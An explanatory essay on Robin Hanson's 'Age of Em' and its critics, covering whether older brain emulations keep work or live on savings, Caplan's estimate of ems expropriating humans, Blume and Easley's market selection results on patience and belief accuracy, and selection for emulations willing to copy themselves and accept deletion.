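Older ems could also lose work to smarter minds that aren't ems. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson asks why some old technologies disappear while others last. Measured by distance driven, asphalt has almost entirely replaced gravel, but builders still use plenty of wood even though steel is available. He argues that an old technology survives when the new one's advantage varies a lot between uses, relative to its average advantage.

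For example, new software might be 20% more productive than ems per unit of compute on average, with the advantage following a bell curve across tasks. If the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, ems are better at almost no tasks, but if it is 30 points, they are better at about a quarter. To stay employed, an older mind needs only one trade in which it is at least as productive as its rivals.

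Software now has an advantage over people because its hardware keeps improving and their brains don't. Ems would run on the same hardware as other software, which removes that advantage, so Hanson expects them to win back many jobs that people had lost to computers and to lose them again only gradually. He thinks ems would keep work that involves many connected considerations, such as senior management, while ordinary software takes the small, self-contained tasks. In his theory, evolution had little room to add brain tissue, so it kept reorganizing what was already there, which made brains well integrated but hard to take apart. Programmers have plenty of memory and start from a blank screen, so they write separate modules and organize them less well. This reasoning helped persuade Hanson that his book had an 80% chance of being a useful guide, up from the estimate of at least 5% he gave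 in the book.

Hanson's contrast fits hand-written programs better than today's AI models, since a trained model is itself a large tangle that is hard to divide into parts. AI has also advanced much faster than he predicted. AI researchers had told him that their fields had come 5 to 10% of the way to human ability in twenty years, and he concluded that two to four centuries remained. He assumed that AI would be less than halfway to human level when ems arrived. If AI reaches human level first, ems may have no period of high demand in which to earn savings.

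### Living on capital

A mind that owns capital can keep running as long as its wages and investment returns together cover its upkeep. If the returns alone are enough, it can keep running even after losing all its work.

In Alexander's example, running an em at normal speed costs $100 a year and a bond pays 1%. An em with $10 in bonds earns 10 cents a year, exactly enough to run at a thousandth of normal speed. The table adds two less drastic options.

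| What the older em does | What wages fail to cover each year | Savings needed at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps working at normal speed for wages worth 91% of her upkeep | $9 | $900 |
| Stops working and keeps her speed | $100 | $10,000 |
| Stops working and runs at a thousandth of the speed | $0.10 | $10 |

Savings too small to support an em indefinitely can still keep her running for a time. If the em in the first row has $500 rather than $900, the money lasts about 81 years. Her returns might also fail to keep up with the rent. If newer minds bid up the price of compute by 10%, a retiree on a fixed income can keep running, but 9% slower. If rents rise by 1% every year, though, she has to reinvest all the interest from a 1% bond to keep up, which leaves her nothing to spend.

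Thousands of copies could also pool their savings at retirement to keep one of them, chosen at random, running while the rest disappear. A thousand copies with $10 each could support one at normal speed. This would give them no more total experience than if each had retired at a thousandth of that speed, so pooling mainly changes which copies live on and how fast they run.

Slow retirement would be cheaper still in the economy that Hanson predicts. If investments doubled every month while rents stayed the same, an em who worked at a thousand times human speed could retire to human speed forever on savings equal to about six subjective weeks of her working upkeep. Retiring at her working speed would take 120 subjective years of upkeep, more than she could save in a century-long career at wages near subsistence. Her lowest useful speed depends partly on memory, which AI Impacts' *Time flies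 when robots rule the earth* names as one of the two main costs of running an em, along with computing hardware. Hanson expects total cost to stay proportional to speed down to about a millionth of human speed.

A slow retirement is risky because the rest of the world keeps going at full speed. In Alexander's example, the em experiences one week every twenty years, and he jokes that someone will bomb the data centre after she has experienced a couple of minutes. Hanson agrees that the instability of em civilization would limit slow retirees' life expectancy.

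Whether slowing down is worthwhile depends on how the rate of return compares with the risk of losing everything. Alexander's em could spend her $10 on about five weeks of life at normal speed. At a thousandth of that speed, she has to survive a hundred years to experience the same five weeks. She can expect to last longer than that only if her yearly risk of losing everything is below 1%, the rate her bond pays.

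### Whether retirees could keep their property

Savings can protect an em only if the law lets her own them. The economist Bryan Caplan expects ems to be slaves. Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em* quotes his view that "ems own nothing" and that humans hold all the wealth. If so, an old em would keep running only if her owner chose to pay for it. Hanson expects ems to own property and the share of income that humans control to fall slowly.

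Much of the argument about security concerns biological humans, who would own the capital at the start of the em era but would all have to retire soon after it began. Hanson thinks they could reasonably hope that ems would leave them alone. People today don't kill retirees and take their belongings, partly because of social ties and partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial institutions that everyone relies on. Alexander reads him as adding that rich ems would hesitate to support confiscation in case they were next, and that slow-running em retirees might become a powerful lobby for property rights.

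In a review on Econlib, Caplan replied that ems live through millennia in one human year. Even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, he calculated, the chance in a human year would be around 40%. The formula is

chance of expropriation = 1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of generations. The result is about 40% when *n* is 100. Caplan doesn't say how long a generation lasts, and the answer depends heavily on it. At Hanson's typical speed, a human year contains a thousand subjective years:

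| Length of an em generation | Generations per human year | Chance within one year | Chance within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 subjective years | 100 | 39% | 63% |
| 25 subjective years | 40 | 18% | 33% |
| 100 subjective years | 10 | 5% | 10% |

Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that Caplan thought he was offering more reassurance than he could. He wrote that having a reasonable hope is not the same as telling people not to worry, and that even if humans survived the year or two of the em era, he could say little about what came next. He did not challenge the calculation. Caplan then asked, again on Econlib, whether his own argument was wrong and, if so, why.

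The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every generation carries the same risk and that the risks are independent, which they might not be. Perhaps there is a 10% chance that em institutions are fragile, with a 5% risk of expropriation per generation, and a 90% chance that they are solid, with no risk. The first generation then has the 0.5% risk that Caplan assumed. But the total risk over a hundred generations is only about 10%, because there is a 90% chance that no generation faces any risk.

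The risk could also change over time. If it halved every ten generations as respect for property became a habit, the total risk would never exceed about 10%. If it grew by 2% per generation, perhaps because humans became less useful allies, the total would reach 79% after a hundred generations. Nobody has evidence for any of these figures, including the original 0.5%. Caplan doesn't expect a robot uprising, because he thinks people would choose docile minds to copy. His calculation is an objection to Hanson's description of ems as ordinary, independent people.

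Working ems would have a personal reason to defend retired ems' property, because they would expect to retire one day. Humans would lack this protection, since no em would expect to become a biological human. But an em who retired to human speed would see as many generations of workers go by each year as humans do, and would share humans' risk if those workers turned against retirees in general.

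A retired emulation might still do well to save. Caplan's risk of about 40% a year is small compared with the returns in an economy that doubles every month. At those rates, living slowly on her returns would give her about 17 times as much expected experience as spending everything at once. If investments returned only 6% a year, living on returns would give her about an eighth as much as spending everything at once. Caplan considers monthly doubling absurd and would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate. On his assumptions about growth and risk, then, a retiree in Hanson's world should spend her savings at once.

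## How markets select on patience and on accurate beliefs

If a retired em spends her savings at once, minds that save will own more of the future economy. Economists have studied this kind of selection for decades. Alchian's argument about which firms survive grew into the market selection hypothesis, the claim that trade moves wealth towards the people who judge probabilities most accurately. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) worked out when the claim holds. They proved that, under certain conditions, how an agent fares in the long run depends only on its patience and the accuracy of its beliefs, and not on its attitude to risk.

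Economists measure patience with a discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives next period's consumption relative to this period's. An agent with a yearly discount factor of 0.95 gives next year's wellbeing 95% of the weight of this year's, and the year after that about 90%.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is about a fixed, finite number of agents who live forever. Each one adds up the satisfaction it expects from consumption in every period, weighted by its discount factor and its own beliefs about what will happen. Extra consumption is worth less the more an agent already has, and its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, so no agent plans to consume nothing. Agents can be wrong about the odds, but they must give some probability to everything that can happen, because an agent who bet everything against a possible event would lose everything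 if it happened.

Markets must be complete, meaning that for every event that might happen next period, agents can trade a security that pays one unit if the event happens and nothing otherwise. An em lawyer could then insure herself against a change in the law that made her skills worthless, and anyone who thought the change unlikely could take the other side. She could also sell claims on her future wages. With complete markets, trade leads to an outcome in which nobody can become better off, by their own beliefs, unless somebody else becomes worse off.

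The economy must also be bounded, which means that total consumption stays between a fixed positive minimum and a fixed maximum.

In Blume and Easley's terms, an agent vanishes if its consumption tends to zero and survives otherwise. The theorem is therefore about losing a share of resources. Agents in the model pay no upkeep, but an em whose consumption kept shrinking would have to run ever more slowly and perhaps stop.

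Impatient agents end up with almost nothing to live on because they follow the plan they prefer, not because anyone cheats them. Each receives an income in every period forever, but it prefers to consume early, and complete markets let it sell even the income it will earn centuries from now.

### Deriving the survival index

Suppose that a boom happens in each period with true probability π, whatever happened before, and that an agent believes the probability is b. If the agent's satisfaction from consuming an amount c is ln c, known as log utility, its best plan is simple. It consumes a fraction 1 − β of its wealth each period, where β is its discount factor, and invests the rest. It puts a fraction b of the investment into the security that pays in a boom and the remaining 1 − b into the security that pays otherwise. If these cost q and 1 − q per unit, the agent's wealth changes by a factor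 of

β·b/q in a boom, and β·(1 − b)/(1 − q) otherwise

All agents face the same prices, so the prices cancel when we divide one agent's wealth by another's. In the long run, booms happen in a fraction π of periods. The natural logarithm of the ratio between two agents' wealth therefore rises, on average, by the difference between their survival indices:

survival index = ln β − D, where D = π·ln(π/b) + (1 − π)·ln((1 − π)/(1 − b))

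D, the relative entropy of the agent's beliefs, measures their average error. It is zero if b equals π and positive otherwise. With log utility, consumption is a fixed fraction of wealth, so an agent with a lower index than another agent loses its share of consumption too.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, show why the same index determines the outcome for agents with other attitudes to risk. Their proof compares agents' marginal utilities, the value each agent places on a little more consumption. With complete markets, changes in the ratio of two agents' marginal utilities depend only on their discount factors and the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. If the first agent has the lower index, its marginal utility grows without limit relative to the second agent's. The second agent's marginal utility can't approach zero, because a bounded economy limits how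 much it can consume. So the first agent's marginal utility must itself grow without limit, which happens only if its consumption tends to zero.

Risk aversion does affect the speed. If both agents have a relative risk aversion of 2, rather than the 1 that log utility implies, the process takes twice as long.

### How much error patience can offset

If two agents have log utility and the same beliefs, but one has a discount factor of 0.96 and the other 0.95, their indices differ by ln(0.96/0.95), or about 0.0105. The patient agent's consumption relative to the other's therefore doubles about every 66 periods. If they start with equal consumption, the patient agent has two thirds of the total after 66 periods and 80% after 132. Its share would take about 880 periods to rise from 1% to 99%.

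A more patient agent can also outlast one with more accurate beliefs. Suppose the true probability of a boom is 0.5. One agent knows this and has a discount factor of 0.95, so its index is about −0.051. A second agent wrongly believes the probability is 0.6 but has a discount factor of 0.98. Its average error is about 0.020 and its index is about −0.041. Because the second agent's index is higher, the perfectly informed agent vanishes.

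Luck matters for a long time, because the two agents bet against each other every period. If they start with equal consumption, the informed agent still has about a 31% chance of being ahead after 100 periods, and about a 5% chance after 1,000.

The table shows how patient an agent must be to match the informed agent's index.

| Believed probability of a boom (true probability 0.5) | Average error | Discount factor needed to match an informed agent with 0.95 |
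|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.950 |
| 0.55 | 0.005 | 0.955 |
| 0.60 | 0.020 | 0.970 |
| 0.65 | 0.047 | 0.996 |
| 0.70 | 0.087 | impossible (above 1) |

Small mistakes do little harm because the average error grows roughly with the square of the mistake, but large mistakes drive an agent out of the market however patient it is. When two agents have exactly the same index, neither pulls steadily ahead, and if only two events are possible, each agent repeatedly comes close to owning everything.

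Prices also come to reflect the winner's beliefs. When the mistaken agent and the informed agent have equal wealth, a claim to $1 in a boom costs about 55% as much as a claim to $1 for certain. As the patient agent takes over, the price approaches 60%, although a boom is no more likely than before. *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (Blume and Easley, 2010) lists a correlation between discount factors and beliefs as one reason markets can fail to select for correct beliefs. If patient minds tended to be optimists, for example, optimism would spread along with patience.

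Agents who learn from experience face weaker selection. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) consider equally patient agents who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and eventually learn the truth. Those who have to estimate more unknown quantities learn more slowly, and they vanish. But with log utility, the relative consumption of an agent with one extra quantity to estimate falls only in inverse proportion to the square root of time, so a hundredfold loss takes about 10,000 periods. An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 suffers the same loss relative to one with a discount factor of 0.96 in about 440 periods.

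### The most patient household

The idea that patience concentrates wealth is much older. In 1928 Frank Ramsey conjectured that patient households would eventually own all the capital. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of this. Mitra and Sorger (2013) confirmed it in Ramsey's continuous-time model. They showed that if households can't borrow, the most patient one owns all the capital after some finite time.

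A household with a discount factor of 0.96 is content to keep its wealth constant if it earns about 4.2% a year, since 1/0.96 is about 1.042, while one with a discount factor of 0.95 needs about 5.3%. As the more patient household saves, capital becomes more plentiful and earns less, until the interest rate settles at 4.2%. At that rate the less patient household would rather spend than wait, so it runs down its savings.

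Ramsey's impatient households still have their wages because they can't borrow, and so can't sell their future earnings as Blume and Easley's agents can. A ban on selling future labour would protect an impatient em in the same way, but only if her wages covered her upkeep. The older lawyer who earned 91% of her upkeep needed capital to cover the rest, so if she were impatient, she would eventually lose her hardware as well as her wealth.

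These results also depend on inheritance. *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth* (Andolfatto and Redekop 1998) models an economy in which some agents die in each period and leave their wealth to heirs whose patience is unrelated to their own. Patient agents are still richer on average, but they no longer own everything, because a saver's fortune often passes to a spender. An em could avoid this by leaving her wealth to an exact copy of herself.

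### Incomplete markets, large populations and other preferences

When agents can't bet on everything, mistaken agents sometimes gain wealth relative to accurate ones, even without greater patience. In an example from Blume and Easley's 2008 survey, two agents can invest in only one asset, which doubles their money each period. One of them knows this, while the other thinks the asset triples it. They have the same discount factor and tastes, and both save more when they expect a higher return. The informed agent saves a quarter of its wealth each period and the optimist saves three eighths. Both earn the same return, so the optimist's higher saving reduces the informed agent's share of their combined wealth from half in the first period to 2.5% in the tenth.

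The informed agent loses because it has no security it can use to bet against the optimist. Blume and Easley also describe a model with only money and one risky asset, in which a patient agent with correct beliefs drops out of the market. In simulations, Rieger (2018, *Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices with Recursive Preferences and Heterogeneous Beliefs*) found that agents with mistaken beliefs survive when they can borrow only against collateral.

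An em economy could easily have gaps of this kind. If a lineage overestimated what its future copies would earn, it might save heavily to finance them, and a better-informed rival might have no way to bet against it. The lineage's share of wealth could then rise because of its mistake.

In a very large population, traders with accurate beliefs can also lose out to traders with wrong ones. Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, imagines an urn containing one red and one white ball. In each period someone draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. One group of traders can see into the urn, so they always know the odds. Each trader in the other group has a fixed belief about the chance of drawing red, and together these beliefs cover every value from 0 to 1. All of these fixed beliefs are wrong, because the odds keep changing. Yet if everyone's relative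 risk aversion is below 1, the uninformed group ends up with all the consumption.

The winners are the traders whose fixed guess matches the long-run proportion of red balls. Some trader's guess is always close, so the group as a whole bets as if it knew what was in the urn. Its members also save more, because each expects an unusually high return from their own bets. The process is slow. With a relative risk aversion of one half, the informed group's relative consumption takes about 10,000 periods to fall a hundredfold. Massari also finds that prices still come to reflect the true odds, even though the traders who knew them have lost their wealth.

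De Long and colleagues argued in 1991 that mistaken traders could prosper as a group even though almost every one of them did badly. Blume and Easley reply that this requires infinitely many different beliefs, because a finite group must vanish if each of its members does. Their reply would apply even to a million ems with slightly different beliefs, though some of them could be lucky for a very long time.

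Selection can also work differently if agents have recursive preferences, which separate how much an agent dislikes risk from how readily it postpones consumption. In Blume and Easley's theorem, the same feature of an agent's preferences determines both. *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* (Borovička 2020) shows that with recursive preferences, an agent with less accurate beliefs can survive alongside a better-informed one or even take over the economy.

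QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, a lecture on this result, explains the forces behind it. An optimist holds more of the risky asset and earns its higher average return, but larger swings in the portfolio's value slow its growth. Expecting high returns may also lead the optimist to save more. Under ordinary preferences, the net effect is always a loss for the less accurate of two equally patient agents, but under recursive preferences it need not be.

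Suppose yearly growth fluctuates with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. One agent estimates average growth correctly, and the other, an optimist, overestimates it by 0.2 points. Both have a relative risk aversion of 5, and their saving responds strongly to returns (their elasticity of intertemporal substitution is 2). By QuantEcon's formulas, the optimist eventually owns nearly everything. If the fluctuations and the mistake are both half as large, both agents survive.

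### How fast selection works

With log utility, the optimist in this example would vanish slowly. Its consumption relative to the informed agent's would halve about every 139 years, and its share would take around 1,800 years to fall from 99% to 1%. Yan's calibrations in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) similarly suggested that selection on beliefs is far too slow to matter much when investors share the same preferences. He also found that slight differences in preferences could let a badly mistaken investor dominate.

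Thinking faster would speed up selection on patience more than selection on accuracy. If ems discounted the future by the subjective year, an em with an annual discount factor of 0.96 would double its consumption relative to one with a factor of 0.95 in 66 subjective years, or 24 days at a thousand times human speed. Selection on beliefs has to wait for bets to settle, and thinking faster would not make a bet on next year's harvest settle any sooner.

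Economic growth brings in a third trait. In an economy that grows without limit, Blume and Easley show, the survival index also depends on relative risk aversion. Leaving out a part that is the same for everybody, it becomes

ln β − D − γ·g

where γ is relative risk aversion and g is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the economy grows each period. The new term has little to do with fear of risk, and it would be there even if the future were certain. An agent with a high γ gets little satisfaction from extra consumption once it is rich. In a growing economy it expects to be rich later, so it spends more now.

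The table shows how much lower an impatient agent's γ must be to make up for a yearly discount factor of 0.95 rather than 0.96.

| Growth of the economy | How much lower γ must be |
|---|---|
| none | no difference is enough |
| 2% a year | 0.53 |
| 10% a year | 0.11 |
| doubling every month | 0.0013 |

In Hanson's economy, which doubles monthly, patience would therefore hardly matter among minds that discounted by the calendar year. Wealth would go to those whose desire for more declined most slowly as they got richer, perhaps because they valued a millionth copy almost as much as the first. The last row doesn't apply to fast ems who discount by the subjective year. At a thousand times human speed, a doubling takes 83 subjective years, so the economy grows by less than 1% per subjective year, and γ would have to be lower by about 1.3. If growth eventually stopped, patience and accurate beliefs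 would again determine who survived.

### When agents can copy themselves

Blume and Easley warn against taking the comparison with biology too far, because markets have no obvious counterpart to genetic inheritance. Minds that can be copied would provide one. If an em cared about her copies' consumption exactly as she did about her own, and she and her copies all had the same beliefs and patience, her whole lineage would behave like one of the theorem's immortal agents.

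The theorem would then predict the lineage's share of consumption but not its share of the population. If two lineages could each afford 1,000 units of compute, one might run 1,000 copies on one unit each and the other ten copies on 100 units each. How many copies a lineage runs on a given income depends on its preferences about copying.

Patience would affect copying too, because making a copy is an investment. Suppose a copy costs $1,000 to set up and earns $45 a year more than her upkeep, a return of 4.5%. An em with a discount factor of 0.96 requires a return of only 4.2%, so she would pay for the copy out of her savings, but an em with a discount factor of 0.95 requires 5.3% and would rather spend the money on consumption. If the impatient em borrowed the $1,000 instead, her lineage would grow, but most of the $45 would go to a more patient lender.

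Wealth could be spread more widely if new copies start with nothing. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, study an economy in which immortal newcomers keep arriving with no wealth. The most patient agents can still end up with all the capital, as Ramsey predicted, but in other cases less patient agents keep some of it. This is probably because newcomers have to build up savings from nothing, which keeps capital scarce and returns high enough for less patient agents to save too. Existing agents in this model ignore the newcomers' interests, so it doesn't describe ems who give each copy a share of their wealth. Their economy might end up closer to Ramsey's prediction.

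### Why long views are still rare

Hanson believes that competition outside financial markets will favour patience too. In *Long Views Are Coming* (2018), he describes history as a contest between organisms, genes and cultures for control of the distant future, though nearly all of them have acted on short-term concerns. Predators plan over part of a chase. Farmers learned to plan a year ahead by saving grain for winter and seed for spring. Organizations now make modest plans a few years ahead. Hanson expects competition to keep favouring units that can plan further ahead, until those that care about the distant future dominate the rest. He would welcome this because he thinks neglect of the future is the world's biggest problem today.

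Few organizations take a long view, which is puzzling if doing so is such an advantage. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson points out that financial returns have long been well above economic growth, so a patient group could buy influence over the future cheaply. A fund that earned 5% a year in an economy growing at 2%, and reinvested everything, would double its share of the economy about every 24 years. Starting with a millionth of the world's wealth, it would own nearly everything in less than five centuries, unless its own saving brought returns down first.

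Hanson considers three explanations. Genes may still control how people value the future. A child carries half of a parent's genes, which would lead parents to discount by a factor of about two per generation, or roughly 2.8% a year if a generation lasts 25 years. Alternatively, cultures may have learned not to trust people with long-term plans or funds, because people plan so badly and steal so often. He leans towards a third explanation, that cultures are still learning how to plan far ahead and have succeeded only in a few areas, such as winning religious converts.

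The survival index helps show why bad planning and theft could matter so much. An organization with a discount factor of 0.98 should easily outgrow an owner with 0.95. But if its managers waste or steal 3% of its wealth each year, almost all of that advantage disappears. With log utility, the organization would then take about 1,100 years to double its consumption relative to the owner's.

Two of the three explanations would apply less to ems. An exact copy is fully related to the original, so there would be no genetic reason to discount by half per generation. An em could also appoint a copy as trustee, and a copy with the same aims might be less tempted to steal. Neither difference would make an em better at predicting the distant future. Hanson thinks poor long-term prediction is partly a problem of incentives, since a failed five-year plan can wreck a career, while the leader of a fifty-year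 plan can retire before it fails. He suggests prediction markets as a remedy.

He also suggests putting slower ems in charge of long-term decisions. An em who discounts by 5% per subjective year and runs at a thousand times human speed gives events five days away half as much weight as events today. A copy of her running at human speed would discount that heavily only for events more than thirteen years away. Organizations might therefore become more patient by changing who makes their decisions, without changing anyone's preferences.

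Vallinder, in *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, questions two steps in Hanson's argument. Hanson has only a handful of examples to show that planning horizons keep getting longer, although Vallinder can imagine technologies that would continue the trend. Vallinder is also unsure whether deliberately planning for the distant future gives enough of an advantage to win in the end. He cites Sunde and colleagues (2022), who found that patience correlates strongly with income per person, productivity, and the accumulation of capital and skills. This fits Hanson's view, but prosperity may also make people more patient.

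Vallinder argues that even if long views will eventually dominate, waiting for them could be dangerous, since people who cared more about the distant future would presumably do more to prevent human extinction. He also thinks it matters which version of patience wins, because there are many ways of caring about the distant future and they are probably not equally good. Patience would keep spreading this way only while groups continued to compete. A stable world government, perhaps one that used advanced AI to stay in power, could end that competition before patient groups dominated.

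## Selection on willingness to copy oneself, work and be deleted

An em who saves can pay for copies of herself, but her lineage grows only if she agrees to make them. Her willingness matters more once copying has made ability common. If every employer can run the best lawyer, no employer has a better lawyer than its rivals, and selection can no longer act on ability. Minds would still differ in whether they agree to be copied, how much pay and leisure they want for each copy, and on what terms they let a copy be deleted.

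Hanson expects the em economy to come close to this. In *The Age of Em*, most wages go to about a thousand clans, each made up of all the copies of one person. The clans' members are about as exceptional as today's heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. Once engineers have scanned a thousand people who compete for jobs and found a thousand useful tweaks, he expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

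### How evenly copying spreads ability

Employers care about both ability and willingness, because both affect the price of the work. Suppose hardware rents for $12 an hour. The most able lawyer drafts 1.3 contracts an hour but won't make a copy unless the copy will have $6 an hour after rent to spend on comforts, so her copies must charge $13.85 a contract. Another lawyer drafts one contract an hour and wants only $1 an hour after rent, so her copies can charge $13 and get the work.

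A taste for leisure is especially expensive, because an em usually occupies hardware while she rests. An em who works 8 hours in every 24 uses three hours of hardware for each hour of work, while one who works 12 uses two. Working the longer day helps her lineage as much as a 50% rise in productivity would. Hanson expects ems to be workaholics who work perhaps 12 hours per subjective day.

The ablest people might refuse to be copied on any terms, but employers choosing from the rest might not lose much ability. Suppose ability follows a bell curve among 8 billion people and only one person in a hundred accepts the going terms, regardless of ability. The thousand ablest people would all be at least 5.2 standard deviations above average, and the thousand ablest of those who accept would all be at least 4.2 above. A commenter in *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's discussion of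 a later book by Bostrom, points out that if many people would accept copying at low wages, finding them takes very little selection.

Ems' abilities would also keep diverging, because whoever invents each improvement will want to profit from it. Shulman notes that if an enhanced em copied herself without limit, she would drive her wages down to subsistence and capture little of the value she created. Inventors would therefore restrict copying. Pirates would have more to gain than they do from today's software, since em labour would be a much larger part of business costs. Hanson adds that an upload who lost a single copy to pirates might have millions of copies enslaved. He imagines uploads who keep their brains in physical skulls rigged to self-destruct.

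Temporary leads in ability need not stop selection on preferences, but they can hide it for a long time. Suppose that in each period one of two lineages, chosen at random, grows 10% faster, while one lineage's greater readiness to copy itself gives it a steady 1% advantage. After 100 periods, the steady advantage is only about as large as the typical effect of luck. After 900, it is three times as large as that effect. But if a lead in ability funds the research that extends it, ability may determine which lineage prevails long before then. Selection on preferences should therefore be easiest to see in trades where the best methods are old and widely known, such as routine contract law.

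All this assumes that an em can refuse. Caplan (2016) expects humans to decide which brains to copy and to pick docile ones. An employer could make a few dozen copies of a worker, give them "life-or-death incentives to excel", and hold every later copy to the standard they reached. Docility would then spread whether or not ems wanted copies. Hanson thinks low wages would remove most of the profit from slavery, because an em who barely earns her rent has little for an owner to take. Supervision would be difficult too. Peter McCluskey, a reader of Caplan's post, pointed out that an owner who checked on fast ems once a day would see them about once every three or four years of the ems' subjective time.

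### Why hard lives would spread

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson starts with human families, noting that most people in rich countries have fewer children than they could support. He argues that this can't last if children inherit their parents' values, because values that lead to larger families will spread. He cites the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States that averaged nine children per family for a century. If all their children survived, stayed in the group and had equally large families, while everyone else only replaced themselves, the Hutterites could grow from a millionth of the population to half of it in about nine generations, or 230 years.

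Hanson thinks the world now changes too fast for such slow selection to keep up. Uploads would remove the delay, because a lineage with the same advantage per week, rather than per generation, would need about nine weeks.

As copying drove wages down, more uploads would decide that another copy wasn't worth making. Those who kept copying themselves would be capable people "who value life even when life is hard", and their values would soon be the most common. Selection could produce values more extreme than those of any original upload only as fast as values drifted with age or adapted to harsh conditions. Hanson sees some sources of new variety, reporting that identical twins who live together differ more than twins raised apart and suggesting that a member of a million-copy family would try even harder to be different. He also fears that someone would use drugs or even torture to change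 uploads' values, restarting them from the same point until it worked. He doesn't advocate this, and suspects that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary.

Hanson expects selection to favour whatever gives a lineage of uploads the highest long-term return on its investments, among which he counts skills and even leisure. Uploads who are reluctant to copy themselves would lose ground, but so would those who make copies just for company. Suppose two lineages each have $100,000 invested at 10% a year, and setting up a copy costs $100. One lineage spends most of its returns on copies that earn only their own upkeep, so its wealth grows by 2% a year. After thirty years it has about 3,200 extra copies and $181,000. The other has made no copies but has $1.74 million, enough to set up more than 17,000. Uploads would give up "frills" that don't pay for themselves, but would not become as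 poor as possible. They would also have few children, because a child costs much more to train than a copy of an adult.

Attitudes to death would change for the same reason. Suppose a lineage can send a thousand copies on separate ventures at a cost of $1 each. Nine in ten fail and lose their hardware, but each success returns $15. The lineage can expect about $1,500 back for its $1,000. Uploads who regard the failures as nine hundred deaths will decline. Hanson expects selection to favour those who consider losing their hardware no worse than forgetting a drunken evening, because they lose only the time since the last copy was made.

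But an upload who is happy to make such copies may still object to being one. Another commenter in *Superintelligence 18* observes that egoists who don't identify with their copies would agree to copying with almost no assurances about the copies' fate. Each copy would inherit the egoism along with the skills, and would care most about its own survival. An original who readily consents could therefore produce copies who resist eviction. An employer who wants a copy to end on schedule needs either a way to force it or a copy that accepts being ended.

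### Whether laws could redirect selection

The bioethicist James Hughes attacked Hanson's essay in his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*. In a 2006 email exchange, which the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published in 2007, the two disagreed about whether selection for cheap, uncomplaining workers was avoidable. Hanson saw no way to prevent it without severe limits on how many copies anyone could make of each upload. Hughes replied that laws could change which traits spread. He proposed banning drugs and chips that make workers loyal, limiting the working week to 50 hours even for people on stimulants, and requiring uploads to spend at least 30% of their computing time on unpaid personal enrichment.

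The 30% rule would protect uploads who value leisure, because workaholics would have to take time off too. But it would raise the hardware cost of each hour's work by 43%, and anyone who broke the rule would avoid that increase.

Hanson illustrated the problem with a minimum wage. Suppose an upload's hardware costs $1 a year but the legal wage is $100. A business with 10,000 employees would have to pay them $1 million a year, but its owner could run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000 a year, plus the cost of hiding the computers. His copies are unlikely to report him. To catch him, inspectors might have to check every computer that could run uploads efficiently, or know how many workers each product requires. They would also have to prevent any country from becoming a "free wage zone", so Hanson concluded that enforcement would have to be global. Hughes agreed, and expected surveillance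 to become cheap enough to make this practical. He wanted voters to decide how much surveillance to accept.

The more such laws require, the harder they would be to enforce. If inspectors caught one offender in ten, a fine of $4.30 per dollar of hardware would cancel the gain from breaking the leisure rule, but the fine for breaking the minimum wage would have to be $990 per dollar. Hanson doubted that regulation could raise uploads' wages to more than about ten times the unregulated level. That objection would rule out a high minimum wage but could still allow modest protection for leisure.

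Hanson and Hughes also disagreed about whether limits on copying would do harm. Hanson thinks creating lives worth living is good, so he sees the copies a law prevents as a loss. Hughes thinks only people who already exist have rights. The novelist David Brin, who commented on the exchange, suggested making the digital world more complex and a little dangerous, so that uploads who invested heavily in a few offspring would do better than those who made copies in bulk.

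### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman thinks competition could favour much more than a tolerance for hard lives. He argues that it would produce superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

His argument begins with the fact that people tire, get bored and sleep. An employer could save an em's state when she is at her most productive, run a copy of that state for each short task, then delete the copy and give the hardware to a fresh one. If a task needed preparation, the employer could save a new state afterwards and start later copies from there. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. One computer running hour-long tasks at human speed would run 8,760 copies a year. Members of a superorganism would accept deletion, but ems who cared mainly about themselves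 would rather escape.

Deletion also makes large training experiments affordable. A lineage could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them, use the best as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. It could test changes to the emulation software in the same way. Suppose an experiment runs a thousand copies for 100 hours each at $12 an hour, a total of $1.2 million, and finds a method that makes the lineage's workers 5% more productive. If the price of their work stayed the same, a lineage with a million workers who each earn $12 an hour would recover the cost in two hours, whereas a lineage with ten would need about 23 years. Some discoveries would work only on the brain that was tested, so the lineage that made them would keep its lead even if rivals stole the method.

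Resetting copies would keep them loyal as well as fresh. A lineage could test one saved state exhaustively, with staged temptations and direct inspection of the software, then run any number of copies with the same motives. It would replace each copy before experience could change those motives. Such copies would also limit their own copying, which would preserve the profits from their inventions.

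Once wages barely cover upkeep, even a modest gain of this kind would let a superorganism price self-concerned ems out of their hardware.

Shulman argues that people with suitable attitudes already exist. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is psychological continuity rather than identity. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of the philosophers asked accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Other people might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. Even an em who cared only about her own future selves would have a reason to make them care about each other. If she cares equally about the two copies she is about to become, she gets more of what she wants when neither favours itself.

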